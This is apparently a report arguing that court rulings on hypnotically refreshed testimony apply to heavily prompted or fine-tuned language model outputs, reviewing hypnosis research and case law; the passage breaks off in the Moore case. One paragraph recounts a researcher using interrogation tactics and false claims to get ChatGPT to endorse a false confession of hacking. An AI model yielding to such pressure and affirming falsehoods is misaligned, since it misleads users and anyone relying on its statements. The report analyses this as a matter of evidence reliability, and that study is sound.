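# Hypnotically refreshed testimony as a precedent for excluding heavily prompted or fine-tuned model outputs

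## The comparison and the terms it needs

Hypnotically refreshed testimony is testimony a witness gives after being hypnotized to improve their memory of the events. Many American courts refuse to hear it, because hypnosis can create the memories it seems to recover. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise a similar problem. People who want to find out what a model contains often give it hundreds of prompts or extra training, then present the result as something the model contained all along. Would the courts' reasoning about hypnosis also justify excluding, or at least limiting, this kind of evidence?

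### A witness and a model

Early on June 22, 1978, someone repeatedly stabbed Jane Sell as she slept in her New Jersey bedroom with the lights off. At the hospital she asked the police to "check out" her former husband, Paul Hurd, but she did not name him or anyone else as the attacker. The police suspected both Hurd and her current husband, David Sell. Three weeks later they took her to Herbert Spiegel, a New York psychiatrist and an authority on hypnosis. Under hypnosis she relived the attack and began to cry, and a detective took over the questioning. The detective asked whether she knew the attacker, and she said yes. Asked whether it was David, she said no, and asked whether it was Paul, she said yes. After coming out of the trance, she said she mistrusted her own thinking. Spiegel and the detective urged her to accept the identification, telling her among other things that the attacker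 would otherwise stay free to try again. Six days later she named Hurd in a statement to the police.

In *State v. Hurd*, the trial judge, Diana (1980), heard two psychiatrists disagree about what had happened during the hypnosis session. Spiegel held that terror had blocked a real memory and that hypnosis had released it. Martin Orne, a hypnosis researcher who testified for the defense, thought the detective's questions amounted to telling the witness the answer. Diana excluded the identification. Justice Pashman, writing for the New Jersey Supreme Court in 1981, affirmed that ruling, though his court was willing to admit hypnotically refreshed testimony under strict safeguards. The court stopped relying on those safeguards in a later decision, *State of New Jersey v. Clarence M. Moore*. These rulings do not mean that Hurd was innocent, and the witness may well have seen him.

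Suppose a novelist suspects a company of training its model on her book. She asks the model for the opening paragraph of chapter three and gets a refusal. Her expert then tries several hundred prompts, some of which quote half the paragraph, and keeps the one reply that matches the book. Or the expert trains the model further on other pages by the same novelist, and it then produces the paragraph almost word for word. The novelist says the paragraph was already in the model and the expert only retrieved it, while the company says the expert put it there.

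Jane Sell could not become an unhypnotized witness again, but the expert can keep an untouched copy of the model and rerun the whole procedure, either on the same book or on a similar one that the model cannot have seen. Running it on the unseen book is a matched comparison, which measures how often the procedure succeeds when there is nothing to find.

### What hypnosis is and why police used it

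Orne, Soskis and colleagues (1985) explained hypnosis to police managers and judges in *Hypnotically Refreshed Testimony*, a report for the National Institute of Justice, the research branch of the US Justice Department. Orne had also taken part in the Hurd hearing, so his position on the subject was already known. They defined hypnosis as involving a capacity to experience changes "in perception, memory, or mood" that the hypnotist suggests. The hypnotist builds rapport with a willing subject and discusses the purpose of the session, then tells the subject to relax, concentrate on the hypnotist's voice, and eventually close their eyes and imagine what the voice describes. To elicit a memory, the hypnotist may suggest that the subject is reliving the event or watching it on an imaginary television screen.

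People vary a good deal in how strongly they respond to hypnosis, and a given person's responsiveness stays fairly stable. Subjects can lie under hypnosis, and untrained people can fake being hypnotized well enough to fool an experienced hypnotist.

Police turned to hypnosis when they had a witness to a crime but few leads. Fear or shock can block recall, and doctors already accepted hypnosis as a treatment. In one famous success, a witness in the kidnapping of a busload of children at Chowchilla, California, recalled a crucial license plate number only under hypnosis. Field reports from the period credited hypnosis with new information or valuable leads in 60 to 90 percent of cases. Orne and colleagues objected that these figures reflected the benefits perceived by the people running the sessions, not the accuracy of what witnesses recalled. Public faith in hypnosis was even higher. Of 167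 students they surveyed at the University of Pennsylvania, 96 percent believed that hypnosis could help people remember things they otherwise could not.

Orne and colleagues accepted hypnosis as a way of finding leads but opposed it as a way of preparing testimony, because leads are easier to check. If a witness recalls a license plate number under hypnosis, police can look up the car, and a wrong number wastes little time. An identification in court may have no support except the witness's word.

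### Admissibility and weight

Admissibility is whether a court may hear a piece of evidence at all, and weight is how much the evidence should count once heard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* makes the same distinction. In an American jury trial, the judge decides admissibility and the jury decides weight. A party who loses on admissibility can still contest weight. For example, Minnesota's Rule of Evidence 104, as published by the Minnesota Legislature, preserves the right to present evidence about weight or credibility to the jury.

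Per se exclusion bars a whole class of evidence, regardless of whether the evidence is reliable in a particular case. Some courts apply such a rule to hypnotically refreshed testimony. Others, according to a summary from NCJRS, the US government's criminal justice reference service, treat hypnosis as affecting the weight of the testimony rather than its admissibility, leave admission to the trial judge, or require procedural safeguards. Several of the courts that exclude it rely on the Frye test, named after a 1923 federal case, under which the results of a scientific procedure are admissible only if specialists in the field generally accept the procedure as reliable.

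### Training, prompting and fine-tuning

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its weights, which are numbers that run into the billions, determine those probabilities. (They have nothing to do with weight in the legal sense.) Training sets them. A training program feeds the model a text, checks what probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and adjusts all the weights slightly so as to raise that probability. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. In symbols, it lowers the loss

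L(w) = −Σ log p_w(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where w stands for the weights and x_t for the token at position t.

Most training texts affect a model's weights only slightly. Some, especially those repeated many times, affect them much more, and the model may be able to reproduce them word for word. After this initial training, developers usually train the model again to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests. A model can therefore hold text or facts that it does not ordinarily produce. In this report, "stored content" means any text or facts that earlier training left in the weights, whether or not the model ordinarily produces them.

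Elicitation is any use of prompting or further training meant to bring out what a model does not show in ordinary use. A prompt is the text that the model continues or answers, and prompting does not change the model's weights. Much prompting is harmless. Heavy prompting means using prompts that lead the model towards an answer, optimizing prompts for a target answer, or making many attempts and keeping only the successes.

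Suppose a model gives each token of a fifty-token sentence a probability of 0.9 when all the earlier tokens are correct. If it samples from those probabilities, it produces the whole sentence with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.005. A single attempt will nearly always fail, but five hundred attempts should yield two or three perfect copies. A reader who sees only those copies will greatly overestimate how readily the model produces the sentence.

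Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Strictly speaking, a fine-tuned model that prints the disputed paragraph is therefore a different model from the one in dispute. Its new output may draw on what earlier training stored, on the fine-tuning examples, or on both. Contamination occurs when content in a report comes from the procedure used to obtain it rather than from the source being examined. A leading prompt or a fine-tuning example can contaminate a model's output, just as a detective's question can contaminate a witness's memory.

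### Five claims that an output may support

Jane Sell's identification was meant to prove that Hurd had attacked her, whereas the novelist offers her paragraph to prove something about the model. Claims about a model come in at least five kinds: that it stores a text, knows a fact, has an ability, believes something, or behaves this way in ordinary use. An output that is good evidence for one kind of claim may be worthless for another.

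The novelist's claim is that a text is stored. Memorization, in the sense that matters to her, is storage of a particular training text, shown by a probability of producing it that is too high for general predictability to explain. A stock phrase from a lease does not qualify, since a model could complete it without ever having seen that lease. Researchers have used elicited outputs in just this way. In a method that Golchin and Surdeanu proposed in 2023, the tester hides one of the four answers to a multiple-choice test question, gives the model detailed prompts, and takes a correct reconstruction as a sign that the model memorized the question. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) reports a trial in which the method did not work: most scores were so low and so close together that they did not reveal which models had trained on the test. ("Contamination" in that title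 has its machine-learning sense of test questions getting into the training data.)

Knowing a fact is different from storing a text. A model may correctly name a minor poet's birthplace however the question is worded, yet be unable to reproduce a single sentence of any biography. Its answer is evidence that it knows the birthplace only if the prompt did not reveal it and a lucky guess was unlikely.

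Tests of a model's abilities often call for heavy elicitation. A safety tester who wants to know whether a model can write working attack code will push it as hard as an attacker would. If the code runs, the model can write it under those conditions, but it may not have been able to before the tester fine-tuned it.

A model belief is a claim the model treats as true across contexts, under challenge and in its reasoning, not merely one it can be made to state. The Intercept (2026) reported an experiment that shows how much the two can differ. Paul Heaton, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, accused ChatGPT of hacking his email and texting his contacts, which it had no means of doing. He used the Reid technique, a confrontational style of police interrogation that treats denials as obstacles. When bargaining failed, he falsely claimed that a real, named employee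 of OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, had told him of a flaw that made the hacking possible. He then drafted a confession and reworked it until ChatGPT endorsed it. The final text accepts the "conclusion" of an investigation that never took place. Heaton supplied the accusation, the supposed evidence and most of the wording, so the endorsement shows what a determined questioner could get ChatGPT to state. It is almost worthless as evidence of what ChatGPT treated as true, especially since its earlier replies had correctly denied the charge.

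Claims about ordinary use are claims about frequency. If a parent complains that a chatbot gives children dangerous advice, the relevant evidence is how often it does so when asked the kinds of questions children ask. One alarming reply out of five hundred engineered attempts is very weak evidence of that frequency, even if the reply is genuine.

### The argument from precedent

The case for treating elicited outputs like hypnotic recall can be set out in four premises.

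1. Courts exclude hypnotically refreshed testimony because hypnosis produces content whether or not the content is true.
2. Heavy prompting and fine-tuning do the same to language models: they produce content whether or not the model held it before.
3. Afterwards, nobody can tell the real content from the induced content.
4. The people who judge the output will trust it more than they should.

Therefore courts, and other bodies that hear evidence about models, should exclude outputs obtained by these methods.

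The argument's account of witnesses closely follows Orne and colleagues. They warned of confabulation, in which people fill gaps in memory with invented detail they believe is true, and held that neither the hypnotist nor the court can reliably tell such detail from accurate recall. They also described memory hardening, a rise in a witness's confidence in both true and false memories after hypnosis. Jurors tend to believe confident witnesses. The corresponding worry about a model is that people may mistake a fluent, exact-looking passage for a printout from a file.

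Unreliability alone does not justify excluding testimony, because courts hear unreliable witnesses every day and let the jury discount them. As Pashman noted, most courts that had faced the question by 1981 treated hypnosis this way, assuming that skillful cross-examination would let jurors judge how it had affected the witness. Excluding testimony therefore requires a reason to think jurors will fail to discount it properly. The two reasons here are that no one can pick out the false parts and that jurors tend to believe them. If either does not hold for language models, the argument may support only caution about how much weight to give their outputs, or safeguards of the kind New Jersey once tried.

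### Whether anyone has made this argument before

Searches of the web and research literature found no court or scholar who has proposed the hypnosis rulings as a precedent for excluding heavily prompted or fine-tuned model outputs. Several people have come close to proposing this from different starting points.

Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025), in *Automatic Minds*, compare hypnotized people with language models at length. They liken confabulation to the false statements that models produce fluently, and a hypnotist's suggestion to a user's prompt. They mention that a hypnotized witness may confidently report suggested details as memories, but their review argues from functional resemblance and recommends better monitoring and system design, not a rule of evidence. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, use the word "hypnosis" for their experimental finding that many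 small, seemingly irrelevant cues in a prompt can together decide a model's answer. Heaton's comparison was with false confessions.

Lawyers have made the broader complaint about AI output without comparing it to hypnosis. A commentary at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, objects to judges consulting chatbots about the meaning of words, arguing that the answers are "malleable and unreliable" whereas empirical data would stay fixed. The law firm Crowell & Moring discusses the malleability of human memory alongside the failings of generative AI.

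The nearest ruling is *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case summarized by the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). An expert witness had checked his calculations with a chatbot but could not recall his prompts or explain the chatbot's sources. The court rejected his valuation as unreliable and speculative. It also held that lawyers must disclose the use of AI in expert evidence, and that AI-generated evidence should face a Frye hearing before admission. Judges in Arizona and Minnesota had used the Frye test to exclude hypnotic recall, so a court could draw on the hypnosis cases at such a hearing. But the calculations in *Weber* concerned a trust, and nobody offered the chatbot's output as evidence about the chatbot itself.

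## What hypnosis does to memory reports

The argument from precedent depends on how hypnosis affects witnesses. Legal writers usually explain these effects by suggestibility, confabulation and memory hardening, which can all occur in a single session but change a witness's account in different ways.

### How an account changes

Suggestibility is a readiness to accept what the questioner implies. A hypnotized person has agreed, in effect, to stop checking whether things make sense, and so can take an answer from the question itself. *Reconstructing Memory through Hypnosis* (Orne, Whitehouse and colleagues, 1988) describes a 1979 experiment in which Putnam showed people a videotape of a traffic accident, hypnotized half of them and asked everyone fifteen questions. Six of the questions hinted at a wrong answer, in the style of "Did you see the stop sign at the intersection?" The hypnotized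 viewers made more errors on those six and did no better than the other viewers on the neutral questions.

The timing of false information seems to matter. When Sheehan and Tilden gave it to people before hypnosis, the hypnotized were no more likely than others to repeat it, although in one of their studies highly hypnotizable people distorted more when they told the story freely. Sheehan, Grigg and McCann gave it after hypnosis had begun, and their highly hypnotizable subjects absorbed more of it than a comparison group pretending to be hypnotized.

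The suggestion can also come from the witness. Someone who already believes they know what happened may picture it under hypnosis and then mistake the image for a memory. This is one reason to worry about the account of Jane Sell, who had mentioned her former husband to the police weeks before she was hypnotized and saw him.

Hypnotized people can confabulate to fill gaps in memory without any hint from the hypnotist. In 1932 Stalnaker and Riddle asked highly hypnotizable people to recall poetry and prose they had learned at least a year earlier. Under hypnosis the group produced about 54 percent more correct words than when awake, but also more incorrect ones. One person who could not remember the second stanza of Longfellow's "The Village Blacksmith" when awake produced one under hypnosis that began "The smithy whistles at his forge / As he shapes the iron band." The stanza sounds like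 Longfellow, but apart from the last line it has almost nothing to do with what he wrote. Stalnaker and Riddle could check the stanza against the poem, but a court usually has no comparable record for checking an eyewitness's account.

Memory hardening changes how confidently witnesses report a detail more than which details they report. A witness who thought the car might have been blue becomes certain that it was. Karlin and Orne (1997) argue in *Hypnosis and the iatrogenic creation of memory* that this weakens the usual link between confidence and accuracy. The link can weaken even when confidence does not rise, as in Putnam's study, where hypnotized viewers made more mistakes than the others but were just as confident. Expectation probably accounts for some of the increase in confidence, since even people faking hypnosis became surer of their answers in one of Sheehan and Tilden's studies.

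A 1983 experiment by Laurence and Perry shows both suggestion and hardening. They interviewed 27 highly hypnotizable people to establish that each had slept soundly through a particular night of the previous week. Then they hypnotized them, had them relive the night and asked whether loud noises had woken them. Seventeen said yes. After the hypnosis, 13 of the 27 remembered the noises as real, 6 of them with complete certainty, and they held to this even when told that the noises had been suggested to them. Some gave these answers immediately and others a week later. Because Laurence and Perry hypnotized everyone, their result does not show how many people would have accepted the same suggestion without hypnosis. Mazzoni, Laurence and Heap, in *Hypnosis and memory*, credit hypnosis research with alerting psychologists that false memories could be created in the laboratory.

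### Better access or a lower threshold

Hypnotized people often report more, and some of what they add is true. One plausible explanation is that hypnosis gives them better access to memory. People recall words better in the room where they learned them. Even picturing the room helps, and hypnotists ask witnesses to do something similar. A hypnotist can also use suggestion to make a responsive subject forget something and then remember it, so suggestion does sometimes affect recall.

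The rival explanation is that hypnosis leaves memory unchanged but makes the witness less cautious about what to report. People normally hold back details they are unsure of. A witness who is relaxed, expects hypnosis to work, and feels less responsible for what they say may start reporting those details.

A simple model shows why better access to memory and a lower threshold for reporting are hard to tell apart. Suppose a witness reports any detail that comes to mind with a felt strength, s, at or above a threshold, c. Better access raises s for some true details, while lowering c leaves every s unchanged. Either change increases the number of correct details reported, so an officer who counts only those cannot tell which change occurred.

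Suppose a witness first reports R right and W wrong details, and hypnosis adds r right and w wrong ones. Accuracy, the share of reported details that are right, goes from R/(R + W) to (R + r)/(R + r + W + w). It falls whenever the new details are less accurate than the old ones. This will normally happen if hypnosis lowers the witness's threshold for reporting a detail, because the witness had more reason to doubt the new details than the ones already reported.

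In a hypothetical case, a witness gives 30 correct details and 5 wrong ones before hypnosis, an accuracy of 86 percent. After hypnosis, the witness gives 36 correct details and 17 wrong ones. The detective can truthfully say that hypnosis produced six new facts, but it also produced twelve new errors. Only a third of the new details are true, and overall accuracy has dropped to 68 percent. If someone had asked the witness to guess before the hypnosis, and the witness had given the same eighteen new details, each with the warning "I'm only guessing," then hypnosis would have recovered nothing and only removed the warnings.

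People who repeatedly try to recall pictures or stories tend to remember more each time, even without hypnosis. Psychologists call this effect hypermnesia. Police generally hypnotize witnesses who have already tried to remember, so part of any improvement may come from trying again. A fair test needs a comparison group that also tries again without hypnosis.

### Making everyone guess

Dywan and Bowers ran an influential experiment in 1983 that included a comparison group. They showed people a set of line drawings and tested their recall repeatedly over a week. At the final session, they hypnotized half of them and gave the other half a motivating talk. Compared with the comparison group, the highly hypnotizable people who were hypnotized reported more new correct drawings and made three times as many errors. Dinges, Whitehouse and colleagues (1992) report in *Evaluating Hypnotic Memory Enhancement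 (Hypermnesia and Reminiscence) Using Multitrial Forced Recall* that less than a third of the hypnotized group's new output was correct.

This looks like a lower threshold for calling something a memory, but it does not rule out better access to memories. Dywan and Bowers required everyone to fill a fixed number of answer spaces, guessing if necessary, but then analysed only the new items that people presented as memories. Hypnosis could therefore still have changed the threshold.

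Stager and Lundy's 1985 study is harder to reconcile with the threshold explanation. Their highly hypnotizable subjects answered more questions about a film correctly under hypnosis, without making more errors. But these subjects could say "I don't know", and the questions contained many accurate details about the film. Perhaps hypnosis only made people willing to voice hunches, which were more likely to be right because of the details in the questions.

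*Hypnotic Hypermnesia* (Whitehouse, Dinges and colleagues, 1988) repeated the experiment but did not allow "I don't know" as an answer. It used the same film, a fifteen-minute lesson on making posters, and the same 40 recorded questions. From 428 volunteers, the researchers chose 78 students who scored either very high or very low on standard tests of hypnotizability. Four to twelve days after seeing the film, every student answered every question while awake and rated each answer from 0 (just guessing) to 3 (certain). The researchers then randomly assigned 41 students to hypnosis and gave the other 37 an irrelevant listening task of the same length. Both groups heard a suggestion that the answers would now come more easily, then answered the 40 questions again.

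Because everyone had already guessed at everything, a lower threshold could not add correct answers the second time. Better access could. The average changes from the first test to the second were these:

| Students | Extra correct answers | Rise in confidence in correct answers | Rise in confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low hypnotizability, awake | 1.91 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Low hypnotizability, hypnotized | 1.76 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
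| High hypnotizability, awake | 2.01 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| High hypnotizability, hypnotized | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

All four groups improved by about two answers, and hypnosis made no difference to that improvement. Hypnosis did affect confidence in wrong answers, which rose most among highly hypnotizable students under hypnosis. Among repeated answers that students had first rated as pure guesses, hypnotized students raised 18 percent to "moderately confident", compared with 5 percent for students who stayed awake. Hardly anyone in either group became certain of an answer they had first rated as a guess.

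Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that hypnosis had raised confidence in wrong guesses but not in correct ones. The evidence for correct guesses is weak. Only 38 students had repeated a correct guess, and among them the hypnotized students were also more confident on average, though the difference could have been due to chance. Orne (1987), in *Reliability of Hypnotically Induced Testimony*, pooled the correct guesses from the same experiment and found that hypnotized students later expressed some confidence in 41 percent of them, against 17 percent for the other students. The threshold explanation depends on a result like Orne's. If hypnosis raised confidence only in wrong guesses, the explanation could not account for the extra true details that hypnotized witnesses sometimes give.

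A week later the researchers showed 59 of the students four of their own answers and asked when they had first given each one. Both groups wrongly attributed over 40 percent of the answers that were new on the second test to the first test. The hypnotized students were no worse at this, but they tended to be more confident that they had known the answers all along, though this difference passed only a lenient statistical test. A witness's claim that "I remembered that before I was hypnotized" is therefore weak evidence without a record made at the time.

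### Whether the result holds up

Dinges and colleagues tested whether a single round of hypnosis might be too little, or come too early, to improve recall. They showed people 40 line drawings and had them fill in 40 blanks on an answer sheet, guessing where necessary. In the first experiment, 48 students returned after a week and tried to recall the drawings once while awake, then five more times either under hypnosis or awake. Recall improved by about the same amount in both groups, but the hypnotized students recovered drawings they had not listed before at a slower rate.

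In the second experiment, 41 students tried to recall the drawings six times while awake and then once under hypnosis. New correct answers had become scarce by the end of the waking attempts and remained so under hypnosis, when the students produced nearly twice as many new confident errors as new correct answers. The more hypnotizable students made more of these errors (a correlation of 0.33) but did not recall more new drawings (−0.03). Every student was hypnotized for the last attempt, so the comparison is with their own earlier attempts, not with a separate waking group.

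Most of these studies came from Orne's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. Readers concerned about this reliance on one laboratory may be reassured that Lundy and another colleague, Lytle, tried to reproduce the Stager and Lundy result and could not.

The picture is less tidy across the wider literature. Steblay and Bothwell (1994), in *Evidence for Hypnotically Refreshed Testimony*, combined 24 studies that compared hypnotized with unhypnotized eyewitnesses. They expressed differences as d, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. For questions that were not leading, the result depended on the delay between the event and the recall:

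- After less than 24 hours, hypnotized people were less accurate (d = −0.29).
- After one to two days they were more accurate (d = 0.46).
- After a week they were less accurate again (d = −0.24).

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.46 puts the average hypnotized witness ahead of about 68 percent of witnesses who were not hypnotized. That is a respectable advantage, and it shows that some studies have favored hypnosis. But it is hard to see why hypnosis would harm recall on the first day, help on the second and harm it again by the seventh. The pattern seems more likely to come from differences between the studies at each delay than from anything about memory. Steblay and Bothwell's findings on the other measures were consistent, with hypnotized people volunteering more errors, forming more false memories and expressing more confidence.

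In 1985, before the forced-guessing results appeared, the American Medical Association's Council on Scientific Affairs saw no scientific evidence that hypnosis improves memory, as Orne and colleagues report in their 1988 chapter. Like Orne, the council distinguished between using hypnosis to find leads, where "even a single correct recall may lead to important new evidence", and using it to prepare testimony. It also recommended safeguards. The Society for Clinical and Experimental Hypnosis and the International Society of Hypnosis both adopted the association's position, though neither had an obvious motive to discredit hypnosis.

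More recent work has not overturned this. In *Remembering what did not happen*, Leo, Bruno and Proietti (2025) review the research and say hypnosis is somewhat effective at improving memory, but they find the studies too contradictory for firm conclusions. They also warn that hypnotic regression, in which a subject relives an earlier time, can unintentionally produce false memories.

### The case for forensic hypnosis

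Defenders of forensic hypnosis can point to crimes it helped solve. The standard example is the Chowchilla kidnapping, though hypnosis contributed less to it than the story usually suggests. According to *Hypnosis, Forensic Use of* (Orne and Dinges, 1987), the witness said he had recalled four characters of the license plate before he was hypnotized. Hypnosis added two more, one right and one wrong. Even so, one extra character can shorten a list of cars considerably. Karlin and Orne add that the witness never had to testify, so the case provides no evidence about hypnotically refreshed testimony.

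A stronger argument is that if terror can block a memory, as Spiegel believed it had for Jane Sell, a calming procedure might release it. Experiments on neutral material, such as a film about making posters, would never reveal this. In 1987 Orne conceded that emotionally charged events were perhaps the one situation in which hypnosis might work, but said that no study of them had yet controlled for a shifting threshold. Rosenthal had found in 1944 that hypnosis improved recall of material learned in a state of anxiety, but several later studies of stressful material did not support his finding. In one of them, which used an upsetting film of workshop accidents, hypnotized viewers recalled no more than the others and made more errors on leading questions.

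Karlin and Orne reply that people generally remember the central events of a highly emotional experience better than other things, and that true amnesia from psychological trauma is very rare. They had seen three cases in more than 50 years of combined clinical practice. A defender of hypnosis could fairly answer that a rule for all witnesses should leave some room for such cases. But the defender would still have no way to recognize such a witness beforehand, or to tell a released memory from an invented one afterwards.

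Some witnesses remember what happened but will not talk about it. The law professor Alan Scheflin, who opposes automatic exclusion, described a New York case he had heard of from a district attorney. A four-year-old girl told her mother that her father was molesting her, then would not talk about it again, even after a year of therapy, until hypnosis relaxed her. New York's rule against posthypnotic testimony kept her story out of court, and she remained in her father's custody. Karlin and Orne doubt the case as Scheflin told it. They ask why the authorities would have left her in the home if the medical evidence of abuse was as solid as claimed, and why nobody tried another way of relaxing her.

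Their doubts weaken the anecdote more than the principle. Helping a frightened person say what they know is different from coaxing details out of someone who is unsure, and the experiments on posters and line drawings tested only the second. But silence caused by fear can look the same as silence caused by forgetting or by never having known. A chatbot's refusal to print the novelist's paragraph is similarly ambiguous, because the model may or may not have memorized it.

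Laboratory studies are unrealistic, as defenders of hypnosis complain, because the subjects are students, nothing is at stake and nobody is a victim. But this does not clearly favor hypnosis. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that their sessions lacked a hypnotist with a theory of the crime, so real sessions may well be worse. Orne and colleagues also cite a large field study by Sloane in which police officers interviewed witnesses and victims of actual crimes, and hypnosis did not improve their memory either.

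Karlin and Orne reviewed case histories that McConkey and Sheehan, two leading researchers in the field, had published of their own forensic work. McConkey and Sheehan had used careful safeguards when they hypnotized witnesses in three murder cases, all of which stayed unsolved, and complainants in two sexual assault cases. One complainant had no memory of anything before she woke naked in a public park. Several weeks after hypnosis, she accused her former employers of abducting and assaulting her. About two years later, on the morning the trial was due to start, the prosecutor discovered by accident that she had reported a dream with essentially the same content two weeks before the incident. The judge dismissed the charges. The safeguards had not revealed the dream. The dream does not prove that her accusation was false, and five cases are far too few to estimate an error rate.

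Scheflin also asks why courts should single out hypnosis when they let juries hear defendants and accomplices, who have strong reasons to lie. Karlin and Orne answer that jurors understand self-interest from daily life and can allow for it, but that hypnotized witnesses are sincere, detailed and confident, and jurors are used to trusting people like that. This answer is persuasive, but the research that Orne and colleagues cite on confidence and credibility concerns ordinary witnesses, so the claim that jurors overrate hypnotized witnesses in particular is an inference.

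Orne thought investigators might get the same benefits without hypnosis. An interviewer could ask a witness to mention anything that comes to mind, including things they are unsure of, and to rate each item on the same four-point scale. His data suggested that this might yield about as much information as hypnosis. Many of the guesses would still be wrong, but each would have a rating, and the witness would keep a better sense of which memories to trust.

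## How courts have ruled on hypnotically refreshed testimony

Most of the leading rulings on hypnotized witnesses came before the experiments that required every participant to guess. Judges around 1980 had less research, and much of it was disputed, but those who looked at it mostly accepted that hypnosis could distort a witness's memory. They disagreed about who should deal with the distortion. Some left it to the jury, and some had the trial judge check how the hypnotist had run the session. Others thought neither the jury nor the judge could deal with it adequately and excluded the testimony.

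### Leaving it to the jury

In the earliest cases, American courts excluded anything that hypnosis had produced. Maryland's Court of Special Appeals was the first to admit such testimony, in *Harding v. State* (1968), holding that hypnosis affects a witness's credibility but not the admissibility of her testimony. Courts in Georgia, Indiana, Florida and North Carolina took the same view, according to the New Jersey Supreme Court's survey in *State v. Moore* (2006). Several reasoned that the witness was still describing what she now remembered, whatever had helped her remember it. Some saw no difference between hypnosis and rereading a document before testifying.

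The comparison with a document is incomplete because the opposing lawyer can read a letter that refreshed a witness's memory and show the jury where her testimony merely follows it. A hypnotized witness may have taken her cue from a change in the hypnotist's voice or a picture in her own mind, and the lawyer cannot examine either. Maryland abandoned the *Harding* rule in 1983, and North Carolina dropped its version a year later.

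### Treating hypnosis as a scientific procedure

The Minnesota Supreme Court set the pattern for per se exclusion in *State v. Mack* (1980). It treated hypnosis as a scientific procedure that had to pass the Frye test, and found that specialists did not generally accept it as a way of recovering accurate memories. The court said that no expert could tell which parts of a hypnotic memory were true. It added that a hypnotized person may come to remember seeing or hearing things that she never saw or heard and could not have. Pashman quoted this passage a year later in *Hurd*. Witnesses are supposed to testify about what they perceived, and a hypnotized witness may be unable to show that she perceived what she describes.

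Applying Frye to a witness extended the test. Pashman's court had previously used its own version only for physical tests such as radar, the polygraph and voiceprints, whereas a hypnotized witness testifies under oath to what she remembers. Pashman nevertheless agreed with the Minnesota court that the test applied, because how far a witness's refreshed memory should be believed depends on the procedure that stimulated it.

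In *People v. Shirley* (1982), the California Supreme Court compared the available approaches and chose to exclude the testimony. It said that safeguards like New Jersey's do nothing about a witness's own confabulation or unwarranted confidence. Stricter safeguards would cause delay and confusion, and the court concluded that the effort was "not worth the candle". It relied heavily on scientists who opposed hypnotizing potential witnesses under any conditions. Most courts that have considered the question since *Mack* have followed Minnesota in excluding the testimony.

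### The six Hurd safeguards

The Minnesota judges asked whether specialists accepted hypnosis as a way of recovering accurate memories. Pashman thought this standard was too high because ordinary eyewitnesses could not meet it either. Like hypnotized witnesses, they fill gaps without noticing, pick up hints from their questioners and grow more certain with time. He instead asked whether hypnosis, in the particular case, was reasonably likely to produce recall about as accurate as normal memory. Based on the expert evidence before him, he concluded that it sometimes was.

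A trial judge following *Hurd* first considered why the witness could not remember. Pashman, relying on what Orne was writing at the time, thought hypnosis more promising where trauma had blocked a memory than where the witness might never have taken in the detail, or had already given conflicting accounts. The judge then examined the questioning for cues. The session also had to meet six requirements:

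1. A psychiatrist or psychologist experienced in hypnosis conducts it.
2. This professional is independent of the prosecutor, the investigators and the defense, and does not regularly work for any of them.
3. A written or similar record shows whatever the police or the defense told the hypnotist beforehand.
4. Before the hypnosis, the hypnotist obtains a detailed account of what the subject remembers, without asking structured questions or adding details.
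5. The hypnotist records all contact with the subject, including the interviews before and after. Video is preferable but not compulsory.
6. Only the hypnotist and the subject are present at any stage.

The party offering the testimony had to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than "more likely than not", that it was admissible. If that party succeeded, its opponent could still challenge the particular hypnosis session before the jury, but could not argue that hypnosis is unreliable in general.

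Jane Sell's session fell well short of the court's rules. Nobody had recorded what Spiegel knew about the case or what Sell remembered beforehand, and two officers were present. Pashman said these lapses alone might not have ruled out her testimony, since the prosecution could not have foreseen the rules. He was more troubled by the detective's questions, the pressure on Sell afterwards and the lack of any other evidence to support her identification. Two justices agreed with the outcome but would have barred such testimony against any criminal defendant.

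Most of the six requirements limit outside influences on the witness or record them. None can prevent her from imagining something on her own, and *Shirley* criticized them for this.

### Deciding case by case

In a fourth group of courts, the trial judge weighs all the circumstances without a fixed checklist. The prosecution must satisfy the judge that the witness's testimony is reliable. Judges ask whether the hypnosis was for therapy or for an investigation, whether other evidence supports the memory, and how closely the account after hypnosis matches the one before. Colorado's judges also consider the hypnotist's training and independence and whether a recording exists, treating several of the *Hurd* safeguards as factors to weigh.

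The best-known federal example is *Borawick v. Shay* (1995), a civil suit by a woman who accused her aunt and uncle of sexually abusing her as a child. She had recovered the memories after hypnosis during treatment. The federal appeals court in New York refused to ban such testimony outright and told trial judges to consider all the circumstances. It upheld the exclusion of her testimony, partly because the hypnotist was poorly qualified and had kept no adequate record.

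The usual complaint about this approach is its cost. Alaska's supreme court, which chose exclusion in 1986, objected that case-by-case review takes time, risks different results in similar cases and "requires judges to become hypnosis experts". The New Jersey court's 2006 survey shows how the states had divided by then:

| Approach | Leading case | States |
|---|---|---|
| Weight only | *Harding* (1968) | 4 |
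| Admission with safeguards | *Hurd* (1981) | 6 |
| Per se exclusion, with variations | *Mack* (1980), *Shirley* (1982) | 26 |
| Case-by-case review | *Borawick* (1995, a federal case) | 9 |

Exclusion has since become slightly more common. The Appeal's *Police Used Debunked Hypnosis on the Only Eyewitness* reports that at least 28 states ban hypnosis-influenced testimony from criminal trials.

### Why New Jersey abandoned its own safeguards

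At about 2:30 a.m. on January 14, 1986, a man woke a 25-year-old woman in her cottage in Somers Point, New Jersey, by grabbing her neck. The court calls her M.A. He demanded money, sexually assaulted her repeatedly and told her not to look at him. Later that day she described him to the police as a Black man, about five feet ten and 175 pounds, with short hair and a short beard. Her description wasn't detailed enough for a sketch. M.A. herself suggested hypnosis, hoping it would help her remember more of his face.

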